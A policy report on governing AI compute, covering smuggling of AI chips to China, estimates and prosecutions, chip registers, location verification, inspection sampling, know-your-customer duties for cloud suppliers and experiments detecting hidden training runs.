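The European Union's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires cloud and data-centre providers to manage cybersecurity risks, report significant incidents and supply their details for an official registry. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. The company that rented out the chips has no corresponding duty to notify anyone or to check that the developer has done so.

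In China, a company needs a telecommunications licence to sell data-centre or cloud services commercially, and the authorities can refuse or revoke it. American law does not require a licence to enter this business. The Chinese licence covers ordinary web hosting as well as AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI put the main duties on companies that offer AI services to the public, and do not create a separate licence for supplying the compute.

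Malaysia has required cloud companies to register for a class licence, a light form of telecommunications permission, since 2022. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export or transit of American AI chips. Neither measure requires data centres to disclose what their customers do. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With those figures, an official could notice that a company had imported 10,000 chips but was using only enough power to run 2,000. The other 8,000 might be in storage or have left the country.

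## How are AI chips diverted, and how much of it is caught?

AI chips usually reach China through a buyer in a third country. The buyer orders servers for an apparently lawful use in a country that may receive them, then sends some or all of them on. The trade is fairly open in China because selling the chips there is legal (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai had installed a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which American law bars from China. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, checked the serial numbers and found that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte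 said it had obtained every export permit and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations. Gigabyte did not know how the rack got to Shanghai.

### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every published total comes from a model. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023. CNAS (2025) put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI published its own estimate in April 2026.

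Epoch AI converted all three into H100-equivalents, which count a more powerful chip as several H100s. The ranges in brackets are 90 percent intervals:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

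Epoch AI's median estimate of the diverted compute would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3 percent of the world's. Epoch reached it by averaging two estimates, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on the black market in China.

The supply-chain estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scales the figure up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about 25 percent of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the top of the range as 60 percent). The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

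Estimates of how many chips are smuggled depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 100,000 smuggled chips are known, the total is a million at a detection rate of 10 percent but only 125,000 at 80 percent. Epoch AI had no direct measurement of the rate and used figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud as a guide.

Epoch AI's black-market estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that users import without a dealer. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

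The similarity of the two results only modestly supports either, because both rely heavily on newspaper investigations and share some cases. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the documented diversion, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

Customs records provide a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit, and the totals don't show which servers contained AI chips.

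Researchers who count only individually documented chips find far fewer. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, since smugglers rarely name the chips in public records.

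### Renting through a third country

None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Such rentals were generally lawful until the remote-access rule took effect in November 2026.

The rentals are probably large. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. A Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027, with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers, is expected to serve a Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report relayed in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia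 placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

If that data centre holds $500 million of servers at Super Micro's prices, it has about 28,000 H100-equivalents. About 23 data centres of that size would match Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. That is the most that customers of all nationalities could rent together, and China's share could be small. China could therefore be renting far less compute than is smuggled to it, or considerably more.

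Checking whether a server is where it should be can reveal smuggling but not rental, because a rented server stays where its owner said it would be. Only the operator's customer records can show who is using a rented server.

### Prosecutions and seizures

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. They did not charge Super Micro itself. The indictment alleges that two of the men had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million of them went to China (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). The contractor has since pleaded guilty to four counts (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to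 divert AI servers*).

In October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of another Californian computer company over servers worth more than $300 million. He allegedly sent them to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial.

The dollar values in such announcements can include chips that never left the country. In an earlier case, Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million of chips, but that figure includes attempted exports, according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China.

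American prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration by mid-November 2026 (Department of Justice, 2026). The penalties can be light. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced one Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026). Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a $100 million shipment could bring in $50 million or more above its cost.

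Prosecutors mostly caught these people after the servers had gone, but customs officers sometimes stop a shipment on its way. In October 2026, Malaysian officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 30 servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). They linked the shipment to a group behind at least five smuggling attempts, with seizures totalling over $25 million (Tom's Hardware, *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*). Those seizures equal less than 1 percent of the $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures for the two previous years. Epoch AI's assumption that 25 percent of smuggling comes to light may be reasonable, but the share that anyone stops is probably far smaller.

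### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Both figures come from a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes. The difference of about 50,000 chips is suspicious, but it doesn't show where they went.

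The Department of Justice says that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation and had announced no charges by 17 November 2026. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies later that month, about 17 months after the inspection. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Huang left in August 2025.

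Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed may not have cut off the company's supply. The Straits Times cites shipping records in which Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. If some of those imports came after June 2025, Nvidia's decision did not stop a server maker from supplying the same group. A government suspension that bound every supplier would have covered those sales too.

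The Shanghai data centre with the Gigabyte rack also has links to Huang. But *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted the rack. Gigabyte has not identified its Malaysian customer.

### End-user checks

An end-user check begins before the sale, when the seller establishes who the buyer is, who owns it, and where the servers will go. The seller then considers whether the order makes sense, for example whether the buyer has enough electricity to run the chips. After delivery, the seller or an official can visit the site to see whether the servers arrived and are still there.

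Checks of this kind are good at exposing buyers that couldn't use what they ordered. According to the Super Micro indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the Southeast Asian company lacked the capacity to store or use the huge number of servers it was buying. Carefully comparing its orders with its data centres should have revealed the mismatch.

Inspections are weaker against a buyer that prepares for the visit, because dummy servers could fool an official who only counts the machines. The Indian Express reports that the Super Micro contractor helped to stage dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China.

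Enforcement mainly requires skilled staff, and BIS has few. Congress gave the bureau about $191 million for fiscal year 2024, for licensing and enforcement across all controlled exports. In 2023, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for stricter controls, argues that BIS lacks the resources to stop smuggling. The November 2026 rule has since added to the bureau's work. BIS also needs the host country's cooperation to inspect a foreign company, which Singapore provided in the Megaspeed case.

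### A register of chips

In a chip register like the one proposed in Asterisk, the designer or server maker could record each chip's serial number, owner and location at its first sale. An official who found a chip could then look up who was supposed to have it.

The Gigabyte case shows that serial numbers are useful even without an official register, since the company could name the original buyer within days of Bloomberg's report. But the rack had been missing for up to a year, and the tracing began only because reporters found its serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. A register would reveal a theft only if someone compared its entries with the machines.

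A chip register would probably cost little compared with the hardware. Manufacturers already give each chip a serial number, and the millions of chips now in operation are fewer than the cars in many national registers. It would be harder to get small resellers to report every sale and to protect information about who is buying how much.

Such a register is still a proposal in 2026. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks because his government could not otherwise monitor who had the chips. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes extending the records to transport. The US government would certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would report to BIS and use digital waybills that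 are harder to forge.

### Location verification

A chip can help prove where it is by responding quickly to a message, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The signature shows which chip replied. Recent Nvidia chips already contain such a key, which customers use to check that the hardware is genuine.

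Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the border. If the answer returns in 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because congestion could delay a reply from Johor by 30 milliseconds. The server should therefore repeat the test and use the fastest result. A chip that never replies might be in Shanghai, in a warehouse, or in a data centre that blocks outside connections for security, so someone would still have to visit to check.

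Location verification would detect chips that had left their region, if their keys stayed secret, but it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor. It requires software on the chips and trusted servers within a few hundred kilometres of the data centres. Most of the cost does not rise with the number of chips. As of December 2026, no American law requires location verification, although the proposed Chip Security Act might do so.

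### Inspecting 10,000 chips

Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips at a data centre in Malaysia, and 500 of them are missing. An inspector picks 100 entries at random, which is 1 percent, and asks to see those chips. The chance that the first chip is present is 9,500 in 10,000, the chance that the second is also present is 9,499 in 9,999, and so on:

(9,500 / 10,000) × (9,499 / 9,999) × … × (9,401 / 9,901) ≈ 0.006

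The inspector therefore has a 99.4 percent chance of noticing at least one missing chip. If each serial number takes five minutes to read and confirm, the inspection takes a little over eight hours.

This is too optimistic, because smugglers usually move whole servers. A typical server contains eight chips, so the data centre should have 1,250 servers. Suppose 62 are missing, which is 496 chips. Checking eight chips in the same server gives the inspector only one chance to find a gap instead of eight:

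| Share inspected | Chance of finding a gap if single chips are missing | Chance if whole servers are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 92 percent | 26 percent |
| 1 percent | 99.4 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 percent | Almost 100 percent | 96 percent |
| 10 percent | Almost 100 percent | 99.9 percent |

An inspector can avoid most of this loss by checking one chip in each of 100 servers instead of every chip in 13 servers. The inspector must also draw the sample from the register, because a sample chosen by the operator or taken from the machines in the room will leave out any missing servers.

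Dummy servers could fool an inspector who checks even a large sample. If the inspector has an even chance of recognising the dummies, and they all look alike, checking more of them helps very little. The inspector needs to query the machines for their serial numbers or hardware keys instead of reading the labels.

Inspections also can't detect diversion at data centres that nobody visits. If BIS inspected one in ten data centres each year and checked 13 complete servers at each, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of discovering a particular diversion that year. Checking 63 servers at each would raise the chance to almost 10 percent. Visiting twice as many data centres and checking 13 servers at each would have about the same effect, with less than half as many extra server checks. Whether the additional visits would be cheaper than the larger samples depends on the cost of travel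 and of getting permission to enter.

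## How could a supplier check what its compute is used for?

The company that runs a data centre is better placed than an inspector to find out what the chips are computing, because it bills the customers, maintains the machines and can switch them off. An inspector can confirm that all the chips are in their racks, but that doesn't show what they are computing.

### Know your customer

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes giving cloud companies a duty that banks already have. A bank must establish who its customers are and who owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. A cloud company would do much the same for any customer whose computing passed a threshold set in FLOP. The scheme would cover American customers as well as foreign ones, unlike the Commerce Department's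 unfinished 2024 proposal.

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 30,000 H100s for four months. The supplier would ask for proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and identity details for anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would check the answers against government registries and ask, in general terms, what the compute was for. The supplier would report the start-up to the government if the start-up matched a "high-risk" profile, for instance because the source of its money was unclear or it wanted far more compute than current leading models had needed.

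The supplier would monitor a customer's overall usage once the work began. If the customer had said it would only run finished models but its usage looked like training, the supplier would have to reassess the customer. The government could order a supplier to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the first threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. They expected most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders far above the threshold usually go through a supplier's sales staff, so the supplier would normally know about them before any chips were switched on.

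Banking shows that such duties need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the US Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also learned to split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is called "structuring".

A supplier learns rather little about how its compute is used from checking customers' identities. Customers can state their purpose, but Egan and Heim concede that suppliers would find such statements difficult to verify.

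### Four roles for the supplier

Heim and colleagues add to this scheme by giving suppliers four roles: securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers tell them and enforcing rules.

Suppliers already do much of the security work by guarding the buildings, updating the machines' built-in software and keeping one customer's work separate from another's. Heim and colleagues think this is enough to stop opportunistic attackers if customers also protect their own software, but almost certainly not government-backed hackers. Better security would support every other rule, because a supplier can't control a model once it has been stolen.

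Suppliers would also need to do little new work to keep records, since they already store details of who rented which machines and when. If a model caused serious harm, investigators could use those records to find out who had trained it, even if nobody had been suspicious during the training. The supplier could keep the details confidential until an authority had legal grounds to ask for them.

To verify a customer's claims, the supplier has to compare them with what it can observe. For example, a developer might say it had trained several small models, none large enough to report. The supplier could check whether the pattern of use fit several small jobs or one large one.

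A supplier can easily cut off a customer's whole account, but it generally can't stop one particular model because it doesn't know which model is on which machine. If it learned that one of a customer's models was attacking hospitals, it might have to shut down everything the customer was running.

### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial suppliers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what information they collect:

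| Information | Do suppliers have it? | What it can show | Can customers disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing a customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether many chips are working on one job | Partly, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some suppliers do | Whether the work resembles training | Partly, probably at a cost in efficiency |
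| Code and data | No | What the model is and what it is learning | Not applicable |

In a large training run, thousands of chips run steadily and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. A supplier can observe this without opening the customer's files.

A supplier can see less when it rents out "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which the customer controls all the software. It may be unable to read how busy each chip is, but it still controls the network and can measure how much power the machines use.

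In the example of the Virginia company whose model can break into hospital networks, the supplier could tell that thousands of chips were training something large, but not that the model was learning to hack or whether the company had tested it for safety. To find that out, somebody would have to examine the model, or the company would have to provide other proof.

### Counting the operations

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how many operations a customer has performed. The simplest method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and by their utilisation, the share of that speed they achieve in practice. For 760 H100s at 40 percent utilisation, the result in operations a second is:

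760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>

At this rate, the chips would take a little over a year to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. The November 2026 rule begins to apply at roughly this number of chips.

Suppliers can do the same calculation from their billing records. An H100 at 40 percent utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim recommend warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the start-up with 30,000 H100s would trigger those warnings after 49 and 78 days and reach the threshold on the 98th day. If it had not passed the identity checks by then, the supplier would have to cut it off.

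The supplier knows the chip-hours exactly but has to measure or assume the utilisation. The same start-up would reach the threshold after only 39 days if its chips ran at full speed. The estimate also depends on the bit length of the numbers the chips process. Counters inside the chips can improve the estimate if the supplier has access to them.

The total can also cover many different jobs. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers keep revising their work. If the start-up used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to develop one model, the training itself may have taken only 2.5 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Compute accounting is therefore a good way to rule out that a customer trained a model above the threshold, but it can't prove on its own that a customer did.

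### Telling training from inference

To learn more, the supplier needs to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). Both pass data through the model. In training, the chips then make a second pass to work out how the model's weights should change, and update them. The second pass takes about twice as much computation as the first. Large training runs repeat this cycle about once a second, and the power the chips draw rises and falls with it.

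Four experiments published between June and November 2026 used these differences. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips can report every second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. Over five rounds, they invented new ways to disguise training, then retrained their detector to recognise them.

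A customer who controls a machine's software might falsify such readings, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electric current with an external probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They then made 680 recordings of disguised training.

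Both of these detectors learned from examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead gave his detector recordings of only the permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything that looked different. He tested it on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. This method suits a rule under which customers declare what they will run.

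Putting a probe on every chip would be a lot of work. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether one meter on a data centre's power supply could detect training from its regular power cycle, even when the cycle's speed drifts. They used only simulated data because they had no measurements from a real facility.

| Experiment | Main result | Hardest disguise tested |
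|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2 percent accuracy | 43–87 percent detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar models | 48–88 percent detected, or at least 98 percent with an added rule |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9 percent of training flagged | At least 99.9 percent flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96 percent of undisguised training detected in five minutes | As little as 27 percent detected in five minutes, but at least 87 percent over a day |

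The low figures in Rahman and Tajdari come from an extreme test, in which the person hiding the training knew how the previous detector worked and used a disguise that the new one had not been trained on. Once the detector was trained on examples of a disguise, it caught every case. Disguised training was also easier to detect when it used several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6 percent, because the communication between chips revealed it. This is encouraging because a frontier model needs thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

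Disguises also make training less efficient. The ones Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well. If that held for large models, a developer would have to rent at least 135 million chip-hours instead of 70 million, and the extra hours would appear on the supplier's bills.

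False alarms may be a bigger problem for suppliers than missed training. Rahman and Tajdari report a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent. If that rate applied separately to every 30 seconds of use, a chip running only inference would cause about 88 false alarms a day. Kimpson waited for several suspicious readings before raising an alarm, and had only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work while catching all 188 episodes of hidden training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would still produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A supplier could choose to act only when many connected chips raised the alarm together, but none of the four experiments tested this on a large cluster.

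The detectors can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Kimpson found that if the operator ran training while the inspector was recording the permitted work, the detector could later miss hidden training. The data-centre meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can set it off.

These experiments make it plausible that a supplier could catch a customer who secretly trained a large model. They don't yet justify cutting off a customer because of an alarm. The supplier should first ask the customer to explain, as Heim and colleagues recommend when a classification is uncertain.

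### Confidentiality and proof from the chip

Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' data without permission unless they must to keep the system working or obey the law. Customers would strongly resist a rule requiring suppliers to inspect their code, because inspection would expose their most valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues would therefore limit suppliers to information such as chip-hours and power use, and suggest that suppliers could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. They add that European privacy law mainly protects individuals, while these customers are large companies.

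This answers worries about privacy better than worries about trade secrets. Google rents compute to Anthropic and also competes with it. Google already knows from its billing how many chips Anthropic rents, but a duty to classify workloads would also require it to work out when Anthropic was training a new model. A law imposing this duty would need to keep the results away from the supplier's own AI developers.

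Customers might one day be able to prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. Many modern AI chips, including the H100, have a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The customer would load an agreed program into it, such as a safety test. The chip would produce a digital fingerprint of the program and, as in location verification, sign the fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A supplier or regulator could then confirm that the customer had run the agreed test without seeing the model.

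Suppliers already sell access to these protected areas, but mostly to keep data private. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated the areas for proving that a developer had run a particular test or used particular training data. One method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the person checking it.

A more ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), could in principle prove that chips had not performed certain operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider framework as still in early design. A government could require suppliers to keep usage records now, but would have to wait to require proof from the chips themselves.

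### Customers who divide their work

A developer could stay below a threshold by using several suppliers. If the start-up rented 30,000 H100s from three companies in turn, for 33 days each, each company would count only about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Heim and colleagues therefore want suppliers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. Each supplier would then record about 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, which is fast enough to pass 10<sup>26</sup> in about 14 weeks, and could ask what the customer planned to do next.

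The rate is less useful if the developer rents fewer chips from each of many companies at once. Heim and colleagues reply that each generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold were set just above the compute used to train the largest existing models, a developer would need more than ten suppliers to hide a new one, and few companies could provide enough chips.

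This reply works for a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations but not for one of 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which three suppliers could share. The world also has many more chips than in 2024, and the start-up's 30,000 H100s are only about 0.2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock at the end of 2025.

Suppliers could check how their compute is used more effectively if they compared records, but American competition law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim point out that the competition authorities have accepted sharing information about cyber threats, and they recommend official guidance for compute. Two suppliers could also use private set intersection, a technique that would show them which customers they had in common and keep the other names secret. A customer that used a different shell company with each supplier would still go undetected unless the suppliers had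 identified the real owner.

A supplier can easily follow training spread over several sites if it owns them all. If different suppliers own the sites, the chips have to send data between them. Suppliers measure the data entering and leaving their buildings, so large transfers at regular intervals might reveal a shared training run. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large models had to be trained on chips in one place. If better software removes that need, suppliers will have to rely much more on such clues and on one another.

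### Developers that supply themselves

All of these checks rely on the supplier being independent of the customer. When Google trains its own models, it is both supplier and customer, so it has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers or having the regulator inspect such companies directly.

An outside power meter could help detect training, because the company could not change its readings with software. The meter would be more useful at a site that the company had declared it would use only for inference than at one where training was expected. Google, for example, is known to train large models, so an alarm showing that training was under way would add nothing. The regulator would want to know how large the model was and whether the company had followed the safety rules.

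### When fewer operations are enough

A fixed threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years developers could use 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to match a model that had taken 10<sup>26</sup>. The 760 H100s could then do in 16 months what would once have taken them more than ten years.

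Egan and Heim accept this problem and want the government to review the threshold regularly with the industry. The government could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks. But each reduction would cover more customers, most of them probably harmless, and would weaken the expectation that very few customers would be near the threshold.

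Inference poses a different problem. A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer, so its abilities can grow without any new training for a supplier to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, and finds no comprehensive plan for governing inference compute. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

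Suppliers can count the operations used for inference as easily as those used for training. The count gives some idea of how many copies of a model are running and how fast, but 1,000 chips answering customer-service questions may look much the same as 1,000 chips searching for weaknesses in a hospital's software.

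## Which risks does diversion control reach, and which need control of use?

Drug law relies on doctors to judge how drugs are used, so a compute licensing law that copied only the DEA's rules would have nobody to make that judgment about compute.

### How chips differ from drugs

A drug tablet can be used only once, so a thief who wants more has to steal again, but a stolen chip works for years. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,000 stolen H100s would perform about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in four years, half the threshold at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model.

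Chips' durability helps inspectors too, because a chip that went missing two years ago still exists and somebody may find it. But approval of a sale has to remain sound for years, during which the buyer may take on new customers or owners. About a year after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance on chips for Chinese companies outside China. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The November 2026 rule went further by covering installed chips whose use changes.

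A yearly quota also affects chips differently from oxycodone. Patients use up most of the oxycodone that manufacturers make, so limiting production limits how much exists, whereas chips accumulate from year to year. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, a customer that took its full yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s three years in a row would have ended up with about 5,100.

A drug has to be taken to have any effect, so locking it in a vault prevents misuse as well as theft. Locking a data centre prevents only theft, because a customer in another country can still use every chip in it remotely. The customer can then take away the finished model, as Chinese engineers reportedly did from Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted exports of some models' weights, but the November rule removed that control, according to National Law Review. Remote use does give a regulator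 one advantage, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas a wholesaler can't get back tablets that a pharmacy has already sold.

The DEA can roughly estimate how much oxycodone the country needs, but nobody could make a similar estimate for compute. Hospitals don't use ten times as much morphine when it gets cheaper, whereas AI developers have bought more compute whenever they could afford it. Sastry and colleagues report that if past trends continued, training one leading model would cost about 2.2 percent of American GDP in 2032, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. They add that nobody would spend that much unless the returns were immense. An official who set a national quota for compute would in effect be deciding how fast AI should advance.

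Current law caps shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, which is the closest it comes to a compute quota. If sales of a chip to American customers rose from 200,000 to 600,000, the cap would rise from 100,000 to 300,000. The cap doesn't depend on what Chinese customers need or what they do with the chips.

Drug schedules are also hard to copy for chips. The DEA can treat heroin more strictly than codeine because they are different substances. BIS can sort chips by processing performance, but that doesn't separate harmless uses from harmful ones, because a customer can use the same H100 to recommend shoes and to search for weaknesses in a hospital's network.

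The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has dealt with this problem by using the customer's nationality as a proxy for how the compute will be used. In its remote-access rule, BIS justifies the restrictions by citing the danger that advanced models will support weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. These are all uses, yet the need for a licence depends mainly on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. This may be reasonable if BIS is mostly worried about foreign armies and intelligence services, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model that an American company builds in the United States.

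### What carries over from drug law

The drug model works better at the top of the supply chain. The drug and chip industries both have few producers, and officials can count what they make. Chips may even be easier to regulate than drugs, because every chip has its own serial number, while one gram of oxycodone looks like any other.

The practice of recording each transfer also carries over from drugs to chips. Suppliers' monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned companies in the five higher-risk countries are due by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review. BIS should therefore have more recent figures than the DEA gets from drug companies that report quarterly.

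The controls can also continue to apply after an item is made into something else. Oxycodone is still controlled after a manufacturer presses it into tablets, and a controlled chip is still controlled after a foreign company builds it into a server. Export law often exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that companies can't rely on this exemption if they know the chips are going to a use that the remote-access rule prohibits.

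All of this helps officials find out where chips went, but a complete record of lawful sales shows little about how the chips are used. The DEA had such records for opioids while registered pharmacies were supplying pill mills.

### The uranium analogy

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium rather than with drugs. Mines produce uranium ore, which processors turn into yellowcake. Enrichment plants then turn this into either low-enriched uranium for power stations or highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may or may not have dangerous abilities.

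The paper concedes that the comparison is inexact, because a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed. An AI chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

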